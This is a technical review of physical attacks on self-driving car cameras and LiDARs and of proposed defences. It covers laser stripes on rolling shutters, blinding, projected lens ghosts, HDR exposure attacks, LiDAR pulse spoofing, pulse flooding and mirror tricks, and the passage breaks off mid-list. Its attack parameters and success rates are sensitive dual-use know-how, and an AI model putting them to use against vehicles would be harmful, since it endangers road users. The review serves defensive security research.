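A flashing laser can alter part of a picture without a visible beam in front of the sign. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of pixels one after another, from top to bottom. A short flash into the lens reaches only the rows that are collecting light at that moment, and leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. The number of rows it affects is about

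(duration of the flash + exposure time) / time between rows.

If a camera reads 1,000 rows in a thirtieth of a second, the rows start 33 microseconds apart. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, a 1-millisecond flash then produces a stripe of about 60 rows. With a night-time exposure of 20 milliseconds, the same flash affects about 630 rows.

In *Rolling Colors* (2022), Yan, Xu and colleagues placed such stripes over traffic lights. They tested five cameras with two recognition programs, and on average made red appear green in about 21 percent of attempts and green appear red in 45 percent. The most vulnerable camera, with rates of 30 and 86 percent, used a sensor that the researchers believe Tesla has in its cars. In a more realistic test, a person at the roadside aimed the laser by hand from 40 to 80 metres away at a car driving at up to 20 km/h. Red appeared green in 16 of 38 trials, and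 green appeared red in 9 of 50. The researchers then replayed their best results in a driving simulator, where the virtual car began to brake or move off within half a second.

They propose two changes to the shutter:

- **Random row order.** The camera exposes the rows in an unpredictable sequence, so the stripe breaks up into single rows all over the picture. A traffic light 50 rows high would contain about 3 of the 60 altered rows instead of all 50, and software could replace them using their neighbours.
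- **Random starting row.** The camera keeps the normal sequence but starts each frame at a different row. The stripe remains whole and jumps around. In this example it would touch the light in about 11 percent of frames and cover it completely in about 1 percent, which is too rare to produce a steady false signal.

Yan and colleagues simulated only the random order, and they show one picture before and after the change but don't report a new attack success rate. Both changes also distort moving objects, which a still picture doesn't show. Neighbouring rows are normally exposed almost simultaneously, but in random order they can be up to a thirtieth of a second apart. An object crossing the picture at 300 pixels a second would then have edges that jump by up to 10 pixels from row to row. A random starting row would cause only one such break, which is probably easier for recognition software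 to handle. Neither change helps against a steady laser, which affects every row.

A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, prevents the stripes. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) points out that the light still enters the camera, so the attack becomes ordinary blinding, which is easier to detect. When set to allow no false positives on the test data, a detector that compares consecutive frames could detect every blinding attack but, in the worst case, only 6.55 percent of the stripe attacks. However, a global shutter needs extra memory in the sensor or a different type of chip, and replacing the cameras in existing cars would be far more expensive than choosing global shutters at the design stage.

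The same shutters would protect against flickering lamps, which a polariser can't remove because their light is unpolarised. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes LEDs that light a sign and flicker too fast for people to notice, while the camera records coloured stripes. With exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, the researchers could make a classifier mistake the sign for a particular other one. At 1/250 of a second, the stripes blurred together and this failed at every distance, but the classifier still misread nearby signs unpredictably. Longer exposures therefore provide some protection, but the paper notes that a camera on a moving car usually needs an exposure shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. It describes global shutters and random row orders as possible defences, but their extra cost may rule them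 out for some vehicles.

Existing cars could use software instead. Köhler and colleagues added a small detector to the first layer of the car's existing object-detection network to limit the extra computation. They trained and tested it on frames from recorded drives, some overlaid with stripes captured by a real camera. Four versions of the detector classified 98.8 to 99.6 percent of 3,560 test frames correctly, missing 7 to 32 attacked frames and raising 0 to 11 false alarms. They changed the computing time by less than 1.5 percent.

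If half of those frames were harmless, 11 false alarms mean a rate of 0.6 percent, or more than 600 an hour at 30 frames a second. Even the version that raised no false alarms could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17 percent, or 180 an hour. All the stripes came from one camera model, and the researchers didn't test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. Before a car could act on its alarms, the detector would need to be trained on stripes from more cameras and to wait for several suspicious frames in a row.

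A second camera with a different exposure or lens could also help detect the attack, because an attacker has to match the stripes to one camera. This only works if the car compares the two images. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, reads traffic lights from its telephoto camera first and keeps the wide-angle camera as a backup, so an attacker could target the telephoto camera.

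## Hoods and diffractive covers against glare and blinding

An attacker can also shine a light straight into the lens and hide much of the scene. Neither an infrared cutoff filter nor a polariser stops an ordinary white lamp. Petit and colleagues blinded the MobilEye camera in 2015 and correlated the distribution of pixel brightness in its image with the light on and off, where 1 means no change. A 5-milliwatt red laser lowered the correlation to 0.15. In the dark, a panel of 940 nm LEDs lowered it to 0.07 from 2 metres away, but in a room lit at 250 lux the same panel left it at 0.99. Daylight is brighter still, so LEDs of this strength are a threat mainly at night.

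They also switched lights on suddenly while the camera faced a black curtain with its exposure set for darkness. The LED panel blinded it for 5.3 seconds from half a metre away. This mostly reflects how long the panel was on, which was about 5 seconds, since the camera recovered 0.3 seconds after it went off. They list an infinite blinding time for the laser. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes this as a camera that never recovered, which sounds like permanent damage. But Petit and colleagues call the blinding temporary, so the camera probably just failed to adapt while the laser was on. Lasers can destroy cameras, though, and the survey cites a 2016 experiment that blinded one permanently.

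To counter blinding, Petit and colleagues proposed several cameras with overlapping views, a removable infrared filter, and lenses that darken in bright light. Five years later, the survey found no other countermeasures in the literature.

Cameras with overlapping views help if one beam can't reach them all. The laser beam was 1.5 millimetres wide at 50 centimetres and the camera's lens was about 5 millimetres wide, so the beam could hit only one lens at a time. But beams widen with distance. A typical laser pointer's beam grows by about 1 millimetre per metre, reaching about 5 centimetres at 50 metres, and a military dazzler's beam can be 12 centimetres wide. Cameras at opposite edges of the windscreen would therefore be much harder to blind together than cameras side by side in one housing.

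The removable filter would slide into place when the camera detected blinding, but an attacker could make the camera move it in and out repeatedly.

### Why a distant laser is dangerous

Rays from a distant laser are almost parallel when they reach the camera, and a lens focuses parallel rays to a point. Diffraction, the slight spreading of light after it passes through an opening, sets a minimum size for that point. With an ideal lens, the spot has a diameter of

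2.44 × wavelength × f-number,

or about 3.2 micrometres for 650 nm light at f/2, roughly the width of one pixel. If the beam fills a lens opening 5 millimetres wide, the light in the spot is (5,000 / 3.2)² ≈ 2.4 million times as intense as it was at the front of the lens.

At 50 metres, a 5-milliwatt laser pointer puts about 2.5 watts per square metre on the lens, about 1/400 of full sunlight. But the Sun is half a degree wide, so the lens spreads its light over an image about 93 micrometres across, while the laser light is focused to a much smaller spot. With ideal focusing, that spot is about twice as intense as the Sun's image. Real lenses focus less sharply, which weakens it somewhat. The effect also spreads beyond one pixel, because electrons can spill into neighbouring pixels and light scattered inside the lens forms a halo.

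Blinding a sensor takes far less light than damaging it. Damaging a silicon sensor typically takes a million to a billion times the light that saturates it, according to *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (Peng, Fleet and colleagues, 2024).

### What a hood blocks

A hood is a dark tube or funnel around the lens that blocks light from the side. Suppose it has length L and a round opening of diameter H, and the lens aperture has diameter D. Light arriving at an angle θ from straight ahead passes through the opening and forms a bright disc of diameter H at the lens. By then, the disc has shifted sideways by L tan θ. It still covers the whole aperture if

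L tan θ < (H − D) / 2,

and misses it completely if

L tan θ > (H + D) / 2.

A hood 20 millimetres long with a 30-millimetre opening and a 5-millimetre aperture leaves the view clear up to about 32 degrees from straight ahead (tan θ = 12.5 / 20) and blocks light from beyond about 41 degrees (tan θ = 17.5 / 20). Between these angles, the hood shades part of the aperture and the picture gradually darkens.

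A hood can be cut to fit a camera's field of view. With the same opening and aperture, the sizes are:

| Field of view | Hood length | Blocks light from beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 47 mm | 21° |
| 64° | 20 mm | 41° |
| 120° | 7 mm | 68° |

Hoods protect narrow-angle cameras best, although a 47-millimetre hood is awkward to fit behind a windscreen. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) object in *GhostImage* that hoods reduce the angle of view, which is unacceptable for many self-driving cars. A hood of the right length doesn't reduce the view, but it blocks only light sources several degrees outside the picture.

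A hood can't block a light source inside the picture, because it has to let in light from everything the camera needs to see. Attackers have good reason to put a source there, since laser attacks can work better from near the front of the camera. In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a flashing laser to put a coloured stripe in a camera's picture, which made a printed pattern near the road fool the recognition software. They aimed at a stationary dashcam from 10 to 30 metres away. The average attack success rate, taken over the best 150 consecutive frames of each video, was 75.5 percent from straight ahead, 87.2 percent at 15 degrees, 71.0 percent at 30 degrees and 35.2 percent at 45 degrees. The 20-millimetre hood would block the laser only at 45 degrees, where the attack was weakest.

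When a laser or the low sun strikes a dirty windscreen in front of the camera, the dirt scatters some of the light towards the lens. That light comes from within the field of view, so a hood behind the glass doesn't stop it.

### Ghosts and flare

Light that reflects or scatters inside a lens causes flare. Some flare takes the form of ghosts, pale shapes that appear when light bounces back from one glass surface and forward again from another. An uncoated surface reflects about 4 percent of the light, so a ghost receives about 0.16 percent (0.04 × 0.04). A lens with six separate elements has 12 surfaces, and any two can form a ghost, so 66 ghosts are possible. An anti-reflection coating that cuts each reflection to 0.5 percent would make a ghost 64 times fainter.

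Man and colleagues used a projector to put patterns into these ghosts. A ghost usually appears in a different part of the picture from its source, so it can cover a traffic sign while the projector stands to one side. In an outdoor test, they put a self-driving car camera on a car's bonnet and the projector at the kerb about 4 metres away. The attack changed a sign into the intended one in 51 percent of attempts at dusk and 43 percent at night, and changing a stop sign into a yield sign worked every time in both conditions. The attack never worked at noon, in sunlight of 40,000 lux.

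A light source outside the picture can still cast a ghost inside it. A hood is most useful against such a source, as long as the source is beyond the angle at which the hood blocks all light. Coatings help at every angle, but Man and colleagues know of no lens, even a coated one, that is free of flare. An attacker would need 64 times the light to produce the same ghost through the coated lens in the example above. The gain would be smaller in practice because most camera lenses already have coatings.

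No published study seems to have measured how much a hood or coating reduces the success rate of a light attack. Measuring this would only require repeating an existing attack at several angles, with and without the hood or coating.

Manufacturing flaws and microscopic scratches from everyday use also cause lens flare, according to *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how flashing emergency lights affect driver-assistance cameras. A hood wouldn't remove flare from an emergency vehicle straight ahead, but cleaning the lens and replacing scratched covers should reduce it.

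Man and colleagues were also working on software that finds ghosts and checks them for malicious patterns. They expected detection to be difficult because ghosts are transparent, harmless ones are common enough to cause false alarms, and an attacker could design a pattern that also fools the detector.

### How a diffractive cover spreads the light

A diffractive cover can act on a laser inside the field of view. It is a transparent plate at the lens with a microscopic relief on its surface. Light that passes through a thicker part falls behind by

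(refractive index − 1) × extra thickness / wavelength

waves. With a refractive index of 1.5, an extra 0.55 micrometres delays green light of 550 nm by half a wave. Delayed and undelayed light cancel in some places on the sensor and reinforce each other in others, and the shape of the relief determines where. The laser then forms a broad pattern instead of a single bright point.

If a laser delivers 500 times as much light as one pixel can hold, a diffractive cover that spreads the light evenly over 1,000 pixels fills each to half its capacity. Software calibrated to the pattern can then subtract it. A laser 1,000 times stronger would saturate all 1,000 pixels. The cover would still reduce the risk of damage, but the laser may blind a larger area of the sensor than it would through a bare lens.

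The cover also spreads the light from every other point in the scene, so the picture is blurred even when there is no attack. Software can reverse the blur if the pattern is known, but this makes the picture noisier. If the cover reduces the contrast of fine details to a tenth, the software has to amplify them tenfold, which amplifies the noise tenfold too.

Peng and colleagues tested this approach in the laboratory in 2024. Their design turns a point of light into five half-rings. It spreads a laser spot about four pixels wide across many hundreds of pixels, which lowers its peak intensity 1,000-fold. Neural networks then fill in the saturated area, reverse the blur and refine the result. During training, another network checks whether the restored pictures look real.

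The researchers imitated the cover with a programmable light modulator and photographed one scene twice, with and without a red laser at about 10,000 times the saturation level. The network that performed best in simulation had a typical error of about 4 percent of the full brightness range in simulation and 8 percent in the laboratory, where a simpler version had an error of 5 percent. They attribute the larger errors in the laboratory mainly to reflections inside the lens, which produced ghost images that were missing from the simulation.

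### NeuSee, a cover for all visible colours

The 2024 cover was designed for red light of 633 nm. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuSee, a system for lasers of any visible colour from 400 to 700 nm. One neural network designs the relief while another learns to restore the pictures. Training rewards a relief that weakens the laser's peak but keeps the scene bright, two aims that conflict. The researchers then fix the relief and train only the restoration network. They used 100,000 photographs with simulated lasers, noise, and flare from dirt, scratches and windscreen damage.

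NeuSee was tested on 1,000 other scenes, each without a laser and at six laser strengths from 10 times to 1 million times saturation. The average error per pixel was 10.1 percent lower than with the half-ring cover. Because this figure is relative, it doesn't show whether a car could read a restored sign.

The paper's text gives NeuSee an average improvement in laser suppression of 5 times over the half-ring cover, but a caption gives 100 times. If the half-ring cover reduces the peak 1,000-fold at every wavelength, a laser at a million times saturation would still peak at 200 times saturation with a 5-fold improvement and at 10 times with a 100-fold improvement. Either way, some pixels would saturate, and the network would have to infer the hidden parts of the scene, as the diffusion model did with laser beams.

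All of these results come from simulation, with a camera quite unlike a car's:

- **Exposure.** The simulated exposure is 0.1 seconds, so little light is needed to saturate a pixel. With the paper's lens and sensor, a million times saturation corresponds to only about 0.75 microwatts of green laser light entering the lens. At 2 milliseconds, a more realistic exposure for a moving car, it would be about 38 microwatts. A 5-milliwatt laser shining entirely into the lens is more than 100 times stronger than that.
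- **Field of view.** The lens and sensor cover about 3 degrees, while a forward camera in a car usually covers 30 degrees or more. The calculations assume that the laser forms the same pattern everywhere in the picture, which is much less accurate for a wide-angle lens.
- **Resolution.** The researchers reduced the pictures from 2,048 to 256 pixels across to save computing time in training. A sign 40 pixels wide on the sensor would be only 5 pixels wide after this reduction.

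Processing speed could be another obstacle. The 2024 software restored 25 pictures a second at 256 by 256 pixels, and a two-megapixel car camera has about 30 times as many pixels. The optical part would protect the sensor immediately, even if the software lagged.

Even a perfect diffractive cover would not stop attacks on traffic signs, because it restores the scene as the lens would have recorded it, including any laser spot or projected pattern on the sign. There seem to be no published tests of a diffractive cover on a vehicle.

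### Films and materials that darken

A film on the outside of the lens would be easier to add to existing cameras. META, a materials company unrelated to Facebook's owner, describes a holographic film for the outer lens of surveillance cameras. It has an optical density of at least 2 at several laser wavelengths, so it passes no more than 1 percent of their light. The company says the film keeps the picture clear and its colours balanced, whereas most laser protection relies on dyes that block much of the visible spectrum. The company mentions no tests on vehicles. The film would work immediately. However, at an optical density of 2, a laser 100,000 times as intense as the sensor's saturation level would still reach the sensor at 1,000 times that level. An attacker could also choose a wavelength that the film doesn't cover.

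Optical limiters instead darken in response to strong light, whatever its source. Petit and colleagues suggest photochromic lenses, like those in glasses that darken in sunlight. They cite vanadium-doped zinc telluride as an example of a suitable material. It leaves pictures in low light unaffected and filters light from 630 to 1,300 nm, a range that excludes green lasers at 532 nm.

The main types of limiter differ greatly in speed. These are typical orders of magnitude, not measurements on car cameras:

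| Limiter | Time to darken | Light lost when clear | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photochromic spectacle lens | Tens of seconds | About 10–15% | Needs ultraviolet light, which windscreens largely block |
| Liquid-crystal shutter with polarisers | Milliseconds, after detection | More than half | Darkens the whole scene unless divided into small cells |
| Nonlinear absorber | Nanoseconds or less | Often 20% or more | Needs very intense light, usually from a pulsed laser |

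An ordinary photochromic lens would be useless against a sudden attack, because a car at 50 km/h travels over 400 metres in the 30 seconds the lens takes to darken. A liquid-crystal shutter is fast enough, but it can respond only after the camera detects the laser, which takes at least one frame.

A more basic problem with putting a limiter on the front of the lens is that the laser's light isn't focused there yet. A 5-milliwatt laser 50 metres away is 400 times weaker than sunlight at the front of the lens, so a coating sensitive enough to darken in response to the laser would be dark on every sunny day. The limiter would have to sit near a focus, where the laser is far more concentrated than the rest of the scene. In an ordinary camera the focus is at the sensor, so the lens would need extra elements to form an earlier image.

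Peng and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no existing optical method combined the required wavelength range, speed, tolerance of strong light, stability and picture quality. Diffractive covers avoid delay and most light loss, but the camera then depends on software to restore the image.

### Cameras that combine several exposures

HDR (high dynamic range) cameras tolerate bright light by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them, using short exposures for bright areas and long ones for dark areas. The review *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) recommends such cameras against simple blinding. If the shortest exposure is a thousandth as long as the longest, it saturates only in light 1,000 times as bright. That is enough for headlights and many lamps, but a laser at 100,000 times the longest exposure's saturation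 level would still saturate the shortest one.

Merging exposures also creates a weakness, because it relies on the lighting staying the same between them. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed lamp that lit some exposures more than others. Depending on the camera, the merged picture came out too dark, too bright or with reduced contrast.

The researchers ran one test with a comma 3X, a windscreen-mounted device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked and the lamp was 3 metres straight ahead, where no hood could block it. A traffic cone became severely darker in 23 percent of the frames, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 91 percent. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot normally displayed a blocked path when an object was in front of the car,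 but with the lamp on, it displayed no path. The researchers did not test whether a moving car would brake.

The attack weakens quickly as distance and ambient light increase. On an iPhone 16 Pro, the median change in brightness fell from 61 units at 2 metres to 13 at 8 metres. It also fell from 60 units in darkness to about 5 at 239 lux, where the change was in the opposite direction.

Domeke and colleagues also wrote a program that checks the brightness of each exposure before merging and discards one that differs too much from the expected value. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60 to 13 percent. But the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures, which made the task easier. A real change in light, such as oncoming headlights, could also make the program discard a good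 exposure. The unoptimised prototype added 109 milliseconds per merged picture, too slow for 30 frames a second.

Some newer sensors avoid the problem by recording the bright and dark parts of the scene at the same time, for example with a large and a small light-sensitive area in each pixel. Domeke and colleagues don't expect their attack to transfer directly to these sensors, though a steady laser could still saturate both areas.

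## LiDAR: rejecting injected pulses and mirror reflections

A camera needs light of every visible colour, but a LiDAR needs only the wavelength of its own laser. Its receiver therefore sits behind a band-pass interference filter, which blocks light outside a narrow band around that wavelength so that sunlight doesn't hide the faint echoes from distant objects. Many car LiDARs use lasers near 905 nanometres. A filter that passes a 30-nanometre band around this wavelength removes about 97 percent of the sunlight that a silicon receiver would otherwise detect.

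The filter doesn't stop laser light within the band it lets through. In *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017), Shin, Kim and colleagues used 905 nm lasers to falsify the readings of a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR that works at 903 nm. Manufacturers can't narrow the band much further because the wavelength of a typical laser diode rises by about 0.3 nm per degree Celsius. A sensor that has to work from -30 to 70°C therefore needs a band about 30 nm wide.

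The attacker's light is also much stronger than the echo. A dark surface 50 metres away scatters the LiDAR's light in all directions and returns only a few billionths of it to the receiver, while an attacker's laser shines directly into the receiver. So even a filter that weakened the attack a hundredfold might not stop it.

Petit and colleagues suggested adding a second LiDAR that uses a different wavelength, so that an attacker would have to spoof both. The second sensor adds cost, and the two wavelengths have to be far apart. The researchers warn that 850 nm light still affects a 905 nm LiDAR.

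### How timing sets a false distance

The VLP-16 LiDAR has a range of 100 metres, so it detects returns for 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, the time light needs to travel 100 metres and back. If an attacker stands 12 metres away, the pulse takes 40 nanoseconds to reach them, and their reply takes another 40 to return. An immediate reply therefore arrives after 80 nanoseconds and produces a point at 12 metres, where the attacker is. If the attacker waits 120 nanoseconds before replying, the reply arrives after 200 nanoseconds and the point appears at 30 metres.

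A point at 6 metres is harder to fake. The false pulse has to arrive 40 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, so the attacker must send it at the moment the LiDAR fires, before the LiDAR's own pulse has reached the attacker. The attacker therefore has to predict when the LiDAR will fire. Several of the defences below make this prediction impossible.

Petit and colleagues could create false points only behind their equipment. They placed an ibeo LUX 3 one metre from a wall and made copies of the wall appear 20 metres away or farther. The sensor's tracking software classified the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars, but it gave one copy three new identity numbers in less than half a second. They attribute the 20-metre limit to a delay of 64 nanoseconds in their cables and circuits. By the distance formula, that delay accounts for only about 10 metres, so something else probably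 contributed.

Two years later, Shin and colleagues used the VLP-16's regular firing to create false points between the LiDAR and their equipment, which was 12 metres away. They could create at most ten points at a time, spread over about 2 degrees. At a distance of 55 metres, 2 degrees spans 1.9 metres, roughly the width of a car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) also identifies the consistent firing sequence as what lets an attacker choose which false points appear.

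Cao and colleagues (2023) hid objects from LiDARs by exploiting their predictable timing. LiDARs and driving software usually discard echoes from very close range, because these tend to come from the sensor's housing or the car's own body. If a LiDAR keeps only one echo per pulse, a strong false echo that appears to come from very close range can replace the true one. The system then discards the false echo, and the object disappears. If the system discards echoes from within 1 metre, the false pulse must arrive within 6.7 nanoseconds of the LiDAR firing. The researchers tested the attack on a vehicle moving at no more than 5 km/h, from up to 10 metres away.

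A simple precaution would be to mark these directions as "echo too close" instead of deleting the points. Software could then distinguish them from empty space, although dirt and raindrops on the sensor would produce the same mark.

### A narrower receiving angle

A rotating LiDAR needs to receive light only from the direction it just fired in. At 20 turns a second, the VLP-16 turns 0.0048 degrees in the time the most distant echo takes to return. Shin and colleagues measured a receiving angle of about 2 degrees, more than 400 times as wide as necessary, which is why they could create ten points with one fixed laser.

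Halving the angle would halve the width of the false object, but at 55 metres the object would still be about a metre wide, enough for a pedestrian. The angle also depends on the strength of the light, since a weak continuous laser produced scattered false points across 20 degrees. Shin and colleagues proposed a narrower angle but did not measure its effect. They note that narrowing the angle reduces the LiDAR's sensitivity, and that designers need some margin for imprecise alignment.

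The sensor's cover can also redirect light into the receiver. When the researchers shone a strong laser at the VLP-16's curved glass from the side, false points appeared in a different direction from the laser. An attacker in the next lane could therefore make a car detect a false obstacle in its own lane. The researchers recommend a flat cover or a different curve or type of glass.

### Random pulse timing

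A LiDAR can vary the timing of its pulses by a small random amount. If the variation is 100 nanoseconds, an attacker who relies on the average pulse interval misplaces points by up to 15 metres, so a false car breaks up into scattered points.

Petit and colleagues worried that this would be difficult for rotating LiDARs, which must turn at a constant speed and record the exact angle of each pulse. Shin and colleagues proposed keeping the rotation constant and varying only the electrical trigger, which they considered the most cost-effective remedy. The error in angle would be tiny, because at 20 turns a second the sensor turns 0.0007 degrees in 100 nanoseconds, compared with at least 0.1 degrees between neighbouring measurements.

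The LiDAR could also skip a pulse occasionally but still check for an echo. Any echo it detected would have to be false. The VLP-16 fires about 18,000 times a second in each layer. If it skipped 1 percent of these pulses, an attack covering 2 degrees would coincide with a skipped pulse about once a second. The LiDAR would lose 1 percent of its points, and other LiDARs on the road would cause false alarms.

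An attacker who replies only to pulses that arrive can get around both random timing and skipped pulses, because each reply is timed from a real pulse and a skipped pulse triggers no reply. However, this attacker can only create points in the direction of the attack equipment and farther away than it, so the equipment itself is the nearer obstacle.

### Coded pulses

A LiDAR can also give its pulses a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint, and reject echoes that lack it. Manufacturers introduced fingerprints to keep neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. They do not publish the details, but researchers believe current products send two pulses and check the interval between them.

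If the fingerprint changes with every shot, an attacker can't prepare a matching pulse in advance. The attacker can still copy a pulse and send it back late, so Shin and colleagues expected that false points could still appear behind the attacker.

More complex patterns need more pulses, and eye-safety rules limit the total power. If a LiDAR splits the energy of one pulse between two, each echo is half as strong. Echoes from large surfaces weaken with the square of the distance, so the range falls to about 71 percent, for example from 200 metres to 141. Better electronics may recover some of this loss by combining the two echoes.

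### How newer LiDARs performed

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDAR models, including newer ones that randomize the timing of their pulses or fingerprint them. They created more than 6,000 false points in chosen shapes, such as a car or a person, but only on the old VLP-16. Both defenses blocked attacks that depend on predicting the LiDAR's pulses.

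They then tried flooding the LiDAR with pulses at a much higher rate than its own, which requires no prediction of its timing. If false pulses arrive more often than once per listening period, every period contains at least one, whenever it begins. The true echoes get lost among them and the points scatter at random. The flood removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. It worked even when the LiDAR randomised its timing, but had much less effect on LiDARs with pulse fingerprints.

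Two later papers seem to disagree about random pulses because they study different attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) recommends LiDARs with random pulses as an effective defence against added false points, which can mislead a car about its own position. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) studies attacks that hide objects. It considers random timing and fingerprints insufficient because a car may still fail to detect pedestrians.

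*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a flood of pulses that also works against fingerprints. A dense stream of pulses sometimes contains the right interval by chance, and a denser stream does so more often. An attack laser overheats if it fires too fast for too long, so the researchers used their knowledge of the scan to fire only when needed, which allowed a pulse rate more than 25 times as high. On three commercial LiDARs, the attack removed over 96 percent of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

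They also tested a car driving at 60 km/h, with equipment that tracked it automatically from 110 metres away. The original flood hid an object in at least 96 percent of attempts until the car was 20 metres away, the braking distance at that speed. A car that first detects an obstacle there will hit it, because the software needs time to react. The faster flood worked every time until the car was 40 metres away. If detection recovers then, the car can still stop, so a fingerprint may prevent some crashes.

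In a separate test, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware failed to detect a mock-up of a parked car and crashed into it. This is much stronger evidence than the laboratory tests, although the road was straight and flat and the attackers knew the LiDAR's height.

A LiDAR can use a fingerprint to identify which echoes to reject, but not to recover a true echo that the false pulses have drowned out. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a LiDAR chip that addresses this problem. The chip chooses random settings for each shot, which the paper assumes an attacker can't predict, even if they know the design. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds* instead proposes rebuilding the scan in software from the full waveform, a record of all the light received over time. Most LiDARs don't output this record,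 so existing cars would probably need new sensors.

Petit and colleagues suggested measuring each direction several times. If three measurements give 40, 10 and 150 metres, the result is invalid. This reveals a flood but doesn't recover the true distance. Taking four measurements per direction would also reduce a LiDAR's rate from 50 scans a second to 12.5. They also suggested a shorter listening period, which leaves less time for false pulses to arrive but reduces the range in proportion.

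### Software that looks for missing shadows and gaps

Software can also check whether a group of points behaves like a solid object. A real car blocks the laser, so there should be few points inside or behind it. If an attacker falsifies only some of the measurements, the other laser pulses still reach the road behind the fake car and produce points there.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduces CARLO, a program that looks for such violations. It checks how much of the space inside a detected object is empty and how many laser beams appear to have passed through it. In the paper's tests, it reduced the average attack success rate from about 80 percent to 5.5 percent.

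Shadow-Catcher (Hau and colleagues, 2021) examines the empty region, or shadow, behind each object. It identified abnormal shadows with more than 94 percent accuracy on KITTI recordings and took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. ADoPT (Cho and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a group of points moves consistently from one scan to the next. It detected more than 85 percent of attacks, with a false positive rate below 10 percent. At ten scans a second, a 10 percent rate would mean one false alarm a second.

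These programs were developed in response to attacks that injected at most about 200 false points, far fewer than a real car produces at close range. Sato and colleagues later created 6,000 on the VLP-16, which is a harder test. A LiDAR that keeps one echo per pulse loses the true point whenever it accepts a false one, so a dense false object also leaves a shadow behind it. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher would probably be less effective against such an object.

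To detect hidden objects, software can look for gaps in the LiDAR points from the road surface. An empty road normally returns many points, so a direction with none is suspicious. But wet or very dark asphalt also returns little light, and a flood of injected pulses fills the gap with random points. The car should treat such a region as unknown, not as free space.

Shin and colleagues note that a strong continuous laser, which saturates the receiver, is easy to detect but impossible to compensate for. They suggest that the car ignore the affected direction, slow down and move to the roadside, but warn that this could be dangerous in heavy traffic. An attacker could also use this response to stop cars.

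### How a mirror adds or hides objects

A mirror attack needs no injected light, because the mirror redirects the LiDAR's own pulse to an object and back. The sensor plots that object behind the mirror at a distance of

distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object.

If a mirror 5 metres from the LiDAR reflects the side of a car another 5 metres away, a false car appears 10 metres away. A mirror can also hide an object behind it by reflecting the pulses towards the sky, so that nothing returns, or towards the road, so that the LiDAR plots ordinary road surface where the object should be.

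Echoes reflected by a mirror have the right wavelength, timing and fingerprint. The new LiDAR chip is meant to use only echoes of its own laser, but that offers no protection against these reflections.

In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested both effects with about $60 worth of mirrors and a roof-mounted Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR. To hide an object, they placed a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from a stationary car. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles tested, and Autoware marked its position as free.

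To make a false object appear, the researchers mounted square mirrors on a board at the edge of an intersection and drove towards it at 8 km/h. With two mirrors, Autoware detected an unknown obstacle. With four, it detected a car with about 65 percent confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74 percent. By the researchers' fitted formula, six mirrors produce about 4.5 times as many false points as two.

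Autoware then drove the car, a Kia Soul, on a route past the six mirrors. The Kia stopped for the false car in every successful attack. At a mirror angle of 30 degrees, the false car appeared late and caused the Kia to stop suddenly near the end of the turn. At 60 degrees, the Kia stopped before turning. All tests took place on a closed campus site in dry weather, so they don't show how a faster car would respond.

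### Checking with a thermal camera

Yahia and colleagues added a small thermal camera, a FLIR One, to the car. When a mirror hid the cone, the mirror appeared in the thermal image as a cool rectangle against the warm road. When the mirror created a false car, the camera recorded no heat source there.

The paper shows example images but gives no detection or false alarm rates. The researchers note that hot weather reduces the contrast, that thermal cameras have low resolution, and that rain or dirt can cover the lens. A small or distant mirror might therefore go unnoticed. The lack of a heat source is also weak evidence that an object is false. A car parked for hours can be nearly the same temperature as the road, so ignoring every cold object would be dangerous.

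They also proposed comparing the LiDAR's readings with those of an ordinary camera or radar, and training a network to recognise mirror echoes by their intensity and shape. They expected the echoes to look unusually perfect, but later measurements of the same recordings found them unusually dark.

### MirrorGuard

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) describe a program that removes false points before the driving software uses them. They first tried three existing checks on 191 false objects from the road study. CARLO and ADoPT detected none of them when the program drew a tight box around each object. Shadow-Catcher flagged 68 percent, but it also flagged every simulated real car at similar distances. The researchers had to rebuild the checks from published descriptions, so the originals might perform somewhat differently. But the failure is unsurprising, because a reflected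 object has a consistent shape and motion.

MirrorGuard relies on three physical properties of mirror reflections. The line from the LiDAR to a false point must pass through the mirror's outline. The mirror is opaque, so no direct echo can come from behind it. The false object is also dark, partly because the light loses power at each of two reflections.

The program works as follows:

1. **Find possible mirrors.** It removes the road surface, groups the remaining points and looks for flat, upright surfaces 2 to 18 metres away. The main test requires a surface to be at least three times as bright as its surroundings at the same distance. The real mirror boards were 4 to 13 times as bright.
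2. **Find objects behind them.** It selects groups of points that lie beyond a possible mirror and mostly within its outline.
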